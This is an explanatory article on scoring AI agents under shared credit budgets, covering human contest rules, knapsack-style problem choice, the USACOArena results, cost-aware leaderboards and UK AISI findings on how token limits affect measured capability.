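# Budget-Constrained Competitions for AI Agents: Credit Limits, Paid Hints and Penalties

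## What a budget adds to a contest between agents

A budget-constrained competition is a test in which AI agents work through a set of problems and pay for their actions from a fixed allowance. An agent here is a language model that acts in a loop: it reads the state of a task, takes an action such as running a command or submitting a program, sees the result and continues. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, feeds back results and enforces limits. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

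A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a grader that checks the outcome. For coding problems, the grader is usually a program that runs the agent's code against tests the agent has not seen. The same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers run several trials and average the results.

Most of an agent's cost comes from inference, which means running the model to produce output. Providers bill inference by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a run that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs $1.60. Agents cost more to run than chatbots because the model keeps no memory between steps. The harness resends the record of the whole run at each step, so by the fiftieth step the model has read the opening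 fifty times. Providers charge less for text they have stored from an earlier call (20 cents per million tokens for this model), but they charge full price for new output.

Most benchmarks give each task its own budget, if they set one at all, so an agent loses nothing by using the full amount every time. When several problems share one budget, whatever the agent spends on one is no longer available for the rest, so it has to decide which problems to try, how far to pursue each and when to give up. Such tests are still rare. *R3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier studies of language models under budgets, and tasks shared a budget in only two of them.

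### The human contests behind the design

In the finals of the ICPC, the International Collegiate Programming Contest for university students, a team of three works for five hours at one computer. Judges either accept or reject each program, with no partial credit. Teams rank by the number of problems they solve, and a tie goes to the team with the lower total time. Only solved problems count toward that total. Each adds the minutes from the start of the contest to the team's first accepted program, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected attempt.

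ICPC's *Judging Notes NAC2024* give the example of a team that solves one problem after an hour and another after two, for a total of 180 minutes. One wrong submission on the second problem would have raised the total to 200. Programs that fail to compile add no penalty, and neither do rejected attempts at a problem the team never solves, though the team still loses the time it spent on that problem.

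The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for secondary-school students, gives partial credit. Under its 2026 rules, contestants face three tasks on each of two five-hour days. Each task is worth 100 points and is split into subtasks, and a contestant keeps the best score on each subtask across all submissions. For example, if one program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and a later one earns 0 and 40, the contestant gets 70. Unlike the ICPC, the IOI does not penalize failed attempts, but each one uses up one of the 50 submissions allowed per task.

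In hacking contests, teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden string. CTFd, a platform for running these contests, lets organisers charge points for hints. In the example from CTFd's *Free or paid hints that users can unlock*, a user with 300 points who unlocks a 50-point hint drops to 250. Scores cannot go below zero, so a user without points cannot buy a hint. CTFd therefore recommends an easy opening challenge so that everyone has points to spend.

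Prices can also rise with difficulty. Schaumann (2021), in *new CtF rule*, told a class at Stevens Institute of Technology that a hint for level 2 would cost 2 points, and so on up to 5 points for level 5. The first three teams to finish would get small bonuses. Each hint went to the whole mailing list, so every team received the hints that any team bought. Schaumann advised teams not to wait for someone else to buy a hint, since they might run out of time.

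### Why minutes do not bind a program

A five-hour time limit already acts as a budget for people. Three students at one keyboard can think and type only so much in that time, and working on one problem leaves less time for the others. The same limit hardly constrains a program, because its operator can run a thousand copies at once on other machines.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports how a system's score rose as it generated more candidate programs. The system used one model, gpt-oss-120b, to write many candidates in parallel for each subtask of the 2025 IOI. It then grouped candidates that behaved alike, ranked the groups in a tournament judged by the same model, and submitted at most 50 programs per problem, the same limit human contestants have. The system scored 332 out of 600 points with 50 candidates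 per subtask. With 5,000 candidates and the same model and submission limit, it scored 447, enough for a gold medal.

A year later, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) ran a related system live during IOI 2026, under the human contestants' time limit, submission cap and ban on internet access, as they report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. It scored 535.4 points, against 498.27 for the best human, and used up to 760 graphics processors at once. For each problem, it generated 200 candidate programs in each of four rounds and 1,000 in a fifth, for a total of 1,800. The model had averaged about 84,000 tokens per attempt on the previous year's problems. At that length, 1,800 attempts take about 150 million tokens.

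The time limit influenced the design but did not make the system use fewer resources. To fit the large batches into the contest window, the team compressed the model, which made it write 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-attempt score by 6.6 percentage points. Ficek and colleagues call the result a comparison under the same time and submission limits, not one of equal resources.

Another flaw of elapsed time as a measure is that it depends on how quickly a provider's servers and network respond, which doesn't reflect the agent's ability. In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, which introduced the USACOArena contest, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) therefore charged no credits for time when they compared models from different companies.

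Designers therefore use credits, a currency specific to the contest. A price schedule lists the cost of tokens, hints and test runs, and sometimes of each minute. Running a thousand copies of a model then costs a thousand times as much as running one, however quickly they finish, and the agent has to stop when it reaches the credit limit. Some designers use a simpler unit. Wang and colleagues count output tokens when the model works without tools, and computing actions when it has tools.

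The same limit constrains some models more than others, since some write far more on the same problem. Budget pressure is how tight a budget is relative to what the model uses without a limit. Wang and colleagues fix this ratio instead of the absolute amount, giving each model either 20% or 80% of its own unlimited use.

### Choosing problems as a knapsack

Choosing among problems under a shared budget is a version of the knapsack problem, the old puzzle of packing a bag with the most valuable items that fit. Suppose an attempt at problem i costs cᵢ credits and succeeds with probability pᵢ, and success earns vᵢ points. With a budget of B credits, the agent should choose the set of problems that makes the sum of pᵢvᵢ as large as possible while the sum of cᵢ stays at or below B. Take three problems, and let the agent pay the cost whether or not it succeeds:

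| Problem | Cost in credits | Chance of success | Points | Expected points | Expected points per credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| B | 4 | 70% | 2 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| C | 9 | 40% | 5 | 2.0 | 0.22 |

With 10 credits, the agent should attempt A and B, which give 2.3 expected points and leave 3 credits unused, rather than C alone, which gives 2.0. With 13 credits, it should attempt B and C, which use the whole budget and give 3.4 expected points, and skip A, even though A is the safest problem. An agent that took the problems in order of points per credit would spend the same 13 credits on B, then A, and have too few left for C, so it would end with 2.3 expected points.

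The opportunity cost of an attempt is what the same credits could have earned elsewhere. With 10 credits, an attempt at C leaves one credit, which buys nothing, so the agent gives up 2.3 expected points to gain 2.0. With 13 credits, an attempt at A costs 3 and leaves 10, which is too few for both B and C. Those 10 credits can earn at most 2.0 expected points on the other two problems, by attempting C alone, while the full 13 would have earned 3.4 from both. An attempt at A therefore gains 0.9 expected points at an opportunity cost of 1.4.

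The shadow price of a credit is what one more credit would be worth. Here it changes in jumps because the agent cannot buy part of a problem. An eleventh credit adds nothing. A twelfth lets the agent buy both A and C, which together are worth 2.9 points, a gain of 0.6. A thirteenth adds another 0.5. The three credits add an average of about 0.37 points each.

A shadow price is useful because it can break one large decision into many small ones. A contestant who knows roughly what a credit is worth can consider the problems one at a time and attempt each one whose expected points exceed its cost in credits times the value of a credit. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method, CLEAR, that uses a shadow price to distribute tokens across questions. This shortcut suits a long list of small problems, but it can fail badly with three large ones. At 0.37 points per credit, it would reject A,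 B and C.

A real agent has no such table. It learns how much of its budget a problem takes by working on it, it can only guess its chances of success, and it may stop partway and keep the unspent budget. Wang and colleagues account for partial spending by running each problem alone at several budget levels and recording how often the model succeeds at each level. They then calculate how much of the budget the model should have given each problem, which may be nothing. Such a reference allocation, which researchers compute afterwards with knowledge the agent lacked during the contest, is called an oracle.

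Expected points are also not quite the right goal when the agent is trying to beat a rival. Suppose the rival has already finished with 4 points and the agent holds 10 credits. If the agent chooses A and B, it can score at most 3 points and cannot win. If it chooses C, it wins four times in ten, though its expected score is lower than with A and B.

### What a limit can do

In the example so far, the agent has to stop once it has spent its credits. The designer can still choose what the agent may do at that point. In the version of R3-Bench with tools, the harness blocks further computation once the budget is gone but still lets the agent submit the work it has.

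Spending can instead lower the score, as a hint does on CTFd. If the example had no credit limit but each credit spent deducted a quarter of a point, A would bring 0.9 points for a deduction of 0.75, B would bring 1.4 for 1.0, and C would bring 2.0 for 2.25. The agent should try A and B and skip C, however many credits it holds. By setting the deduction, the organisers have in effect announced the shadow price, so the agent no longer has to work it out.

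In the ICPC, time only breaks ties, and the 20 penalty minutes do not shorten anyone's five hours. Under such a rule, any real chance of a point outweighs any saving. The agent should attempt all three problems, for 16 credits and 4.3 expected points, and save credits only where doing so gives up no chance of scoring. A contest can also use credits as both a limit and a tiebreaker. In USACOArena, an agent must stop when it reaches its credit limit, and among agents with equal scores, the one that used fewer credits ranks higher.

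Finally, the organisers may only report what the agent spent, without counting it in the score. In the sample test for a coding agent in Anthropic's guide, graders decide whether the agent passed, while the tester separately tracks metrics such as tokens, tool calls and delay. The agent again has every reason to attempt everything, and readers of the results must weigh score against spending themselves. Suppose one agent scores 4.3 points for 16 credits and another scores 2.3 for 7. Neither beats the other on both measures. If no third agent beats either of them on both, they lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on both score and spending.

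Some researchers, including Zhou and colleagues, want to charge agents credits during the test, so that each agent has to weigh one use of its credits against another. Others prefer to let agents run, record what each one spends, and compare their scores at several budgets.

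## The case for making agents pay during the test

Most coding benchmarks record only whether the final program is correct, so an agent that succeeds on its first try gets the same mark as one that succeeds after forty failures. Zhou and colleagues objected in a 2025 workshop abstract, an early version of the USACOArena work, that this assumes "infinite tokens, container minutes, and developer patience". (A container is an isolated environment for running code.) Companies that deploy agents pay for every call to the model and every repeated test, and Zhou and colleagues called an agent "dead on arrival" if it cannot budget for these costs.

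Budget-constrained competitions also test how well an agent decides when to stop. An agent might have to choose between spending 15% of its remaining budget on a second solution and using a rougher method that takes less. Programmers make choices like this all the time. Agents don't face this choice in an ordinary benchmark, because another attempt doesn't use up any budget.

Recording what each agent spends is a simpler way to expose waste, but it shows only what an agent spends when spending has no consequences. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens on a problem, the record doesn't show whether it could have solved the problem under a limit of 20,000. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that agents treat the budget as "an active control signal, rather than a passive cost metric". At each step, its agents estimate the least and the most they will still need, and raise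 an alert when they are unlikely to finish.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to work outside programming contests. Its 304 tasks come with a stated budget and a price for each action, and the best action depends on the evidence the agent has found so far. The agent should use cheap evidence when that is enough and pay for a stronger model only when the reasoning requires one. Some tasks have no answer because they rest on a false premise, and the agent should stop spending on them.

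The case is stronger because costs are hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that token use in coding tasks varies widely and that predictions of it are poor. Because operators can't reliably forecast what each task will cost, they have to leave some decisions about tasks and budgets until the run is under way. Either the agent or a harness could make those decisions. A harness could, for example, cut off every attempt at a fixed spending limit, so testing the agent's judgment is worthwhile only if the agent can do better than that.

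Charging agents during a task may also help train them. Zhou and colleagues propose USACOArena as a training ground for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Lin and colleagues trained models on budget awareness and found that they became better at stopping early and raising alerts. In the abstract of their published paper, Zhou and colleagues call a strict credit economy "essential" for developing efficient swarms, which are groups of agents working in parallel. Their experiments cannot support that claim, because they tested agents under such an economy but did not train any.

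### How USACOArena works

Each USACOArena match uses the 12 problems of one USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) contest, three from each of its four divisions, which rise in difficulty from Bronze through Silver and Gold to Platinum. A Bronze problem is worth 1 point, a Silver problem 2, a Gold problem 5 and a Platinum problem 10, so the maximum score is 54 and one Platinum problem is worth more than all six Bronze and Silver problems together.

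As in the ICPC, a program earns points only if it passes every hidden test. Zhou and colleagues preferred this to the IOI's partial credit because, in professional software, a program that works 99% of the time still has a bug. They also liked the ICPC's large set of problems, which rewards quick, practical solutions over original algorithms. They did not use actual ICPC problems because they considered them too hard for the models of the time.

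They also avoided tasks from real software projects, where missing documentation or vague requirements can make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to how it spends. Contest problems avoid this because each has a complete statement and a definite answer. However, they are less like the deployed work that motivates the argument, where a programmer with an unclear request may have to spend part of the budget finding out what the customer wants.

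On each turn of the contest, the server sends the agent the rules, the problems, and its own score, solved problems, penalties and credits used. The agent also sees the current rankings, which list each rival's score and spending and whether the rival is still active. An agent that sees it is behind could gamble on a Platinum problem.

The agent replies with one of five actions: view a problem, buy a hint, run its code on test cases it has written, submit a program, or end its participation. The server and the agent communicate through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, so researchers can enter different agents without rewriting the contest.

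The agent's goal is to score as many points as possible within a limit of 20 million credits. It may continue as long as

action costs + αT ≤ credit limit

where action costs are what it has spent on inference, hints and tests, T is the elapsed time, and α is the price of time in credits. In the comparison between models, α is zero, so only the action costs count. The total that breaks ties has an extra term:

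credits consumed = action costs + αT + penalties

Each rejected submission carries a penalty of 100 credits. The penalty appears only in the second formula, which is used to break ties, so it never brings an agent closer to the limit. Suppose an agent spends 14 million credits on inference, buys two hints at 1,500 each and makes 40 rejected submissions. It has used 14,003,000 credits of its limit, but in a tie it counts as having consumed 14,007,000. Unlike the ICPC, USACOArena also penalizes programs that fail to compile, and it penalizes rejected submissions on problems the agent never solves.

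Zhou and colleagues' prompt contains advice, although they describe it as an objective account of the rules with no strategic guidance, so that any strategy is the agent's own. In a passage marked as important, they write that "solving problems is much more important than minimizing the consumed credit" and urge the agent to solve as many as possible. This is accurate, since credits only break ties, but it encourages agents to attempt many problems and spend freely.

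The prompt is also confusing about penalties. It sets the penalty for a wrong submission at "100 points" in the same list that gives a Bronze problem 1 point, but elsewhere it says that penalties matter only in ties. An agent that took the first figure literally would conclude that one wrong submission could cancel a perfect score.

### What each action costs

The price schedule, as a share of the limit, is as follows:

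| Action | Credits | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hint with general contest strategy | 500 | 0.0025% |
| Hint with a textbook passage | 1,000 | 0.005% |
| Hint with a solved example problem | 1,500 | 0.0075% |
| Test run | 10 | 0.00005% |
| Wrong submission | 100 | none (counts only in ties) |

Zhou and colleagues set each model's inference price in proportion to what its provider charged in September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google, and GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's version of GPT-5 for coding agents, both cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so a credit buys the same amount of text from either. The same credit buys about nine times as much output from DeepSeek-V3 and two thirds as much from Claude Sonnet 4.

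The paper does not state how many credits a token costs, but the spending it reports would be consistent with a credit being worth about a millionth of a dollar. For example, Gemini used 104,275 credits in two calls on one easy problem. At that rate, it spent about 10 cents, enough for at most some 10,000 tokens of output, which is plausible for a model that reasons at length before writing a short program. The limit would then be worth $20, and the most expensive hint would cost as much as 150 tokens of Gemini's output, or roughly a hundred words.

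The relative sizes do not depend on this estimate. Zhou and colleagues also ran Gemini on each of the season's 48 problems separately, and a call to the model cost about 183,000 credits on average, as much as 122 of the most expensive hints. The whole limit would pay for about 110 such calls. A hint with a 1% chance of saving one call would be worth about 1,830 credits, which is more than its price, though the agent would also pay to read it.

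Test runs and wrong submissions take even less from the budget, at 10 credits for a test run and none for a wrong submission. An agent that is unsure of its program can therefore submit it and get a verdict on the hidden tests using fewer credits than it would need to run its own tests. In both cases, nearly all the credits go to the call that produces the program. The ICPC's penalty for a wrong submission is much heavier, since 20 minutes is one fifteenth of a five-hour contest, while the 100-credit penalty here is 1/200,000 of the credit limit.

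A price tests an agent's judgment only if it sometimes changes what the agent should do, which is the principle behind the tasks in *EcoAgent-Bench*. By this standard, only the price of inference matters in USACOArena. Gemini used 13.76 million credits per contest on average. Hints accounted for about 2,500 of them and penalties for about 4,100, together less than 0.05%. With these prices and no charge for time, the credit system works as a token budget, although Zhou and colleagues present it as a unified economy of tokens, hints, tests and penalties.

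### What Gemini spent on problems it could not solve

In the separate runs, Gemini had ample credits for each problem and nothing else to spend them on. Zhou and colleagues used these runs to gauge how hard the problems were, but the runs are also the paper's best evidence that agents waste resources when nothing makes them economize. The reported costs add up to 42.3 million credits for the 33 problems Gemini solved and 151.7 million for the 15 it failed, so 78% of the credits went to problems it never solved. Gemini did not give up on any of those 15 problems, and each run ended just past 10 million credits, apparently at a cap, after between 19 and 49 submissions.

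Gemini solved 33 problems, 31 of them for less than 3 million credits each. If it had abandoned each attempt after 3 million credits, it would have lost the other two problems, worth 7 of its 97 points, but spent 82 million credits instead of 194 million.

That rule was chosen with hindsight, but it is crude, and a harness could apply it without any judgment from the agent. It would have saved 70% of the credits spent in the failed runs. Lin and colleagues tested five agents in four environments and found that stopping early saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. Neither figure accounts for the successes that a stopping rule would cut short, such as the two problems Gemini would have lost.

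The separate runs also show that, for Gemini, a contest with the 20-million limit is more a test of when to give up than a knapsack problem. The problems it solved in any one contest took between 4.9 and 15.2 million credits in total, so all of them would have fitted within the limit. Gemini didn't need to choose among these problems, but it did need to avoid spending credits on the ones it couldn't solve, because two failures at 10 million credits each use up the whole budget. This may also be why doubling the limit did not raise its score, since the extra credits could go to more failed attempts.

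### Results for eight models

In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested eight models on the four contests of USACO's 2024–25 season. A model had to solve an easy Bronze problem to qualify for a contest, and each model that qualified ran five times. In January, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to qualify after using about 30 million credits and 449 submissions on the three Bronze problems without solving any.

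The averages per contest were as follows. The last column is the average penalty divided by 100.

| Model | Score (of 54) | Credits consumed (millions) | Share of the limit | Wrong submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0 | 13.76 | 69% | 41 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 9.4 | 4.71 | 24% | 3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 2.3 | 7.25 | 36% | 227 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.6 | 11.73 | 59% | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.7 | 1.34 | 7% | 30 |
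| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.4 | 1.29 | 6% | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1% | 14 |

Gemini and GPT-5-Codex took the top two places in every run, with Gemini first in about 70%. Zhou and colleagues compare scores between 9 and 24 to USACO's Gold division, the level of talented secondary-school competitors.

More than half of Gemini's overall lead comes from the US Open, the hardest of the four contests, where Gemini averaged 14.6 points and GPT-5-Codex 3.0. In February, the averages were much closer, at 13.2 and 12.0. GPT-5-Codex never scored below 3 in any run, so all five of its US Open runs must have scored exactly 3. Its scores also varied more than Gemini's. Its best run reached 29 points, which requires at least one Platinum problem, since the other nine problems are worth only 24 together. Gemini's best run reached 19.

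The four models at the bottom of the table averaged less than one point and left at least 93% of their credits unspent. An agent with almost no points gains very little by saving credits. Zhou and colleagues designed the contest to expose waste, but these models seem to have given up too soon. Or they may have had no chance of solving the remaining problems, in which case stopping did not lower their scores.

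### Why Gemini finished ahead

Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to strategy rather than skill. Gemini attempted many problems and had many submissions rejected. GPT-5-Codex attempted fewer, solved most of them and usually had its solutions accepted on the first submission. They regard GPT-5-Codex as the more capable problem-solver because it had the higher peak score, but they call Gemini "a more effective competitor". They describe the bottleneck on GPT-5-Codex's average score as "purely strategic" and conclude that broad exploration can beat cautious precision.

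The peak scores are weak evidence for this, because if two models have the same average ability, the more erratic one will usually have the higher best score. In its separate runs, Gemini also solved one Platinum problem from the December contest and one from January, each for less than 4% of the contest limit. The problems it solved separately were worth a total of 34 points for December and 29 for January, at least as much as GPT-5-Codex's best run. In the contests themselves, Gemini averaged only about 14 points in those two months.

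These comparisons rest on a single run per problem, with up to 10 million credits for each. They still suggest that Gemini, too, scored well below what its ability allowed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it kept to safer, lower-scoring problems although it could solve some Platinum ones. This shortfall supports their broader claim that agents handle a shared budget badly, but not the contrast between a skilled GPT-5-Codex and a shrewd Gemini.

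There is a simpler explanation for the order of the top two in the rules. Credits only break ties and wrong submissions don't use any of the budget, so an agent does best to keep trying while it has credits left. Gemini came much closer to doing this than GPT-5-Codex. In separate runs on the US Open problems, Gemini needed 14 submissions to solve one Silver problem and 27 to solve another. GPT-5-Codex made about three wrong submissions in an entire contest, so it could hardly have solved a problem through repeated attempts like these.

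GPT-5-Codex, the more cautious agent, would have won if the organisers had deducted enough points for spending. It earned about 2 points per million credits, while Gemini earned about 1. A deduction of half a point per million credits would have left the two almost level at about 7 points each, and any larger deduction would have put GPT-5-Codex first. The agents might have played differently under that rule, but the finding that boldness beats caution depends on spending not lowering an agent's score.

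Making many attempts is not enough to win, because repeated attempts help only a model that has some chance of solving the problem. Qwen3-235B used two and a half times as many credits as GPT-5-Codex but scored about a sixth as many points. GLM-4.5 made 227 wrong submissions per contest and averaged 2.3 points.

Some of Gemini's high credit use in the contest totals probably reflects a habit of processing more text rather than an aggressive strategy. In three of the contests, Gemini and GPT-5-Codex solved the same easy Bronze problem to qualify, in about the same number of calls, but Gemini used between 3.7 and 14 times as many credits on it. The two models have the same token prices, so Gemini processed more text for the same result.

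GPT-5-Codex may still have made a mistake by leaving an average of 15 million credits unspent, since the prompt put solving problems well ahead of saving credits. It is unclear whether spending more would have earned it more points. Separate runs on each problem would help answer this, but Zhou and colleagues report them only for Gemini.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether instructions could change how a model plays. When the prompt urged Gemini to be aggressive and opportunistic, its February score rose from 13.2 to 14.7. A long prompt with worked examples lowered the score, because it used up credits without improving the model's decisions. They conclude that cautious and aggressive profiles are built into the models, but the scores they report are for Gemini, which was already the aggressive one. A more informative test would have given GPT-5-Codex the same instruction to see whether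 it kept going.

All these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and apparently no one has published a run with newer ones. The judgment that ICPC problems are too hard is already out of date, since an AI system outscored the best human at the 2026 IOI. Zhou and colleagues planned to update the contest with each season's problems, so that models could not have seen them in training. The latest USACO season provides new material, with three online contests in early 2026 followed by an invitational US Open (USACO, *2025-2026 Finalists Announced*, 2026).

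Stronger models would also change what the contest rewards. Agents that solved all 12 problems would tie at 54 points, and the one that had used the fewest credits would win. Even then, a wrong submission would cost far less than the call that produced it.

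## The case for reporting cost and testing at several budgets

Some researchers who would rather not charge agents during a test want testers to publish each agent's cost next to its score, so that readers can choose the trade-off between cost and score that suits them. Others worry that an agent might fail under a single fixed budget only because it ran out of tokens. This is a serious problem when testers want to know whether a model could do something dangerous.

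### Why a score needs a cost beside it

A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so retrying can raise its score. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and a checker recognises correct answers, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 5%, fifty attempts give a 92% chance. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from nearly zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and to over 30% with a million.

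They then checked whether published agents did better than plain retrying. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, they ran three agents that debug their code, reflect on their mistakes or search through alternative solutions. They compared these with a strategy they call warming. If the model's program fails the example tests, warming reruns the same model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. None of the three agents was significantly more accurate than warming. Two cost over 50% more, and the third cost over 50 times as much.

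Kapoor and colleagues conclude that testers should control for cost even if they don't care about money, because otherwise they can't tell whether an agent scored higher because of a better design or because it made more attempts. They acknowledge that the elaborate methods might help on problems harder than HumanEval's.

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, found much the same for reasoning methods. They allowed each method about 20 calls to the model or 10,000 tokens per question. Their baseline, self-consistency, asks the model the same question many times and takes the most common answer. On five sets of mathematical, common-sense and multi-step questions, it matched or beat methods in which copies of the model debate each other or the model criticises its own answers. Debate gained little from extra rounds, apparently because the debaters' answers grew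 more alike and could converge on the same mistake.

Voting also has limits. Wang, Jain and colleagues use a simplified model in which each question has a fixed probability of being answered correctly. As votes accumulate, the majority becomes almost certainly right if that probability is above one half and almost certainly wrong if it is below. Extra votes therefore eventually stop helping, whereas with a reliable checker, even a model that is usually wrong benefits from more attempts. Because the value of extra budget depends on the method and the task, a score at a single budget can mislead.

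### Prices that readers can change

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish researchers, who want to know whether a change to a model improved it, from companies choosing a product. Researchers have good reason to leave out dollar costs, since prices fall over time and a large provider may charge less for reasons unrelated to the model. Companies need the dollar figure because that is what they will pay. Testers can serve both groups by publishing input and output token counts along with the cost, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

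A reader can reprice the tokens in a recorded run. This is an advantage over a contest with its own currency, such as USACOArena, where a reader cannot work out what an agent would have done at different prices because it might have made different choices.

A reported cost still depends on how the testers arranged the tasks. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of NovelQA, a benchmark that asks all its questions about a novel at once. They compared models that read the whole novel with systems that first retrieve the relevant passages, and found them about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much on NovelQA, but less than a twentieth as much when users asked their questions one at a time, because the models without retrieval then had to process the whole novel again for each question.

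Developers can also use cost figures to make an agent cheaper before it starts work. On a set of questions that require several Wikipedia documents, Kapoor and colleagues searched for prompts that were both accurate and short. Compared with the standard method of choosing prompts, this cut the cost of running GPT-3.5 by 53% and Llama-3-70B by 41%, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 questions. Developers can therefore remove some waste without the agent having to know its budget or judge how to spend it.

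### Reading a Pareto frontier

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a team at Princeton, publishes scores and costs side by side. Its *USACO* page covers 307 problems from the same olympiad that supplies USACOArena. Each agent attempts all of them, with no shared budget. The newest models in the table date from August 2025. These are seven of its 13 entries:

| Model | Problems solved | Total cost | Marked as Pareto optimal |
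|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Medium | 69.7% | $64.13 | Yes |
| o4-mini High | 58.0% | $44.04 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 High | 51.5% | $267.72 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.0% | $28.10 | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.1% | $2.78 | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 38.1% | $8.18 | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.0% | $1.46 | Yes |

Claude Opus 4.1 is easy to rule out because GPT-5 solved more problems at less than a quarter of the cost. DeepSeek V3 likewise beat DeepSeek R1 on both measures. No agent beats any of the remaining five on both measures, so all five would lie on the Pareto frontier as defined earlier, but the leaderboard marks only three of them.

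This fits Kapoor and colleagues' stricter definition, which accounts for buyers who can mix two agents. A buyer who sent a random two thirds of the problems to GPT-5 and the rest to DeepSeek V3 would pay about $43.70 and solve 59.5% of the problems on average, beating o4-mini High on both cost and share solved. Sending 40% of the problems to GPT-5 would beat GPT-4.1 in the same way, solving 51.3% for about $27.30.

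The frontier also shows the cost of each additional solved problem. Moving from Gemini 2.0 Flash to DeepSeek V3 solves 37 more problems for $1.32, or less than 4 cents each. Moving from DeepSeek V3 to GPT-5 solves another 94 for $61.35, or about 65 cents each. A buyer who values a solved problem at a dollar should choose GPT-5, and one who values it at 10 cents should choose DeepSeek V3. If the contest had penalised spending in its scores, the organisers would have made that choice for everyone when they set the penalty.

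These figures come from a single run of each agent, and the gap between the two DeepSeek models is only three problems, so it could easily be due to chance. The harness also matters. The full table has a second entry for GPT-4.1, presumably in a different harness, which solved 25.4% of the problems and cost $197.33.

### How a fixed limit can hide ability

Reporting cost does not settle how much testers should let an agent spend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, argues that testers should report a curve of scores across budgets instead of one score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five to ten of them on each and limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt.

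The methods were simple. When a run grew too long for the model to read in full, the harness replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the harness reported whether each answer was correct. In the other half, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. On the two cybersecurity benchmarks, it always reported whether the model had succeeded.

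To plot success rate against budget, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached a correct answer. The run counts as a success at that budget and every larger one, and as a failure at every smaller one. If one run succeeds after 1 million tokens, another after 6 million, and a third never does, the success rate is one third for budgets from 1 million up to 6 million tokens, and two thirds from 6 million on. A single set of long runs is therefore enough to estimate the success rate at every smaller budget.

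They compared the score at their own limit with the score at the largest budget that testers typically use:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Typical budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
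| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The case for larger budgets is much stronger on some of these benchmarks than on others. HealthBench scores barely moved even though the limit was hundreds of times the typical budget. The FrontierMath gain rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The two software benchmarks already had large budgets, so there was less left to gain.

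The amount of capability a limit appears to hide also depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which presents the results for a wider audience, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table shows much smaller gains because it starts from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens. Both comparisons are fair, but the 25% figure applies only to testers who stop at about 1 million tokens.

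A tester can check whether a limit came too early by looking at how fast the score was still rising when the runs ended. McFadyen and colleagues measure this as

slope at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

which gives the gain in percentage points for a tenfold increase in tokens, if the trend continued. A model that rose from 50% to 51% in the second half of its budget would have a slope of about 3.3. They treat a slope below 1 as a sign that the curve is levelling off. On TerminalBench, all six models were still above that threshold at 10 million tokens, so even this study didn't find the most they could do.

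The curves also help explain why newer models score higher. A model can improve by solving harder tasks, by solving the same tasks more reliably, or by using fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, were more reliable on five, and used significantly fewer output tokens on only four. A tester who used one fixed limit would see the higher score but couldn't tell which of these changes caused it.

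### Why this matters for dangerous abilities

A company choosing a coding assistant may never use 50 million tokens on one task, so a test with a low limit may suit its needs. But someone planning a cyberattack might willingly use that many. If a safety test stops early, a government or developer could conclude that a model can't carry out an attack when it only needs more time. Tests at low budgets still matter because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, they show what people with few resources could do.

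The effect is clearest on AISI's set of narrow hacking tasks. In March 2026, AISI reported that models did not solve about 8% of its tasks until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The later study included 71 such tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving at that limit.

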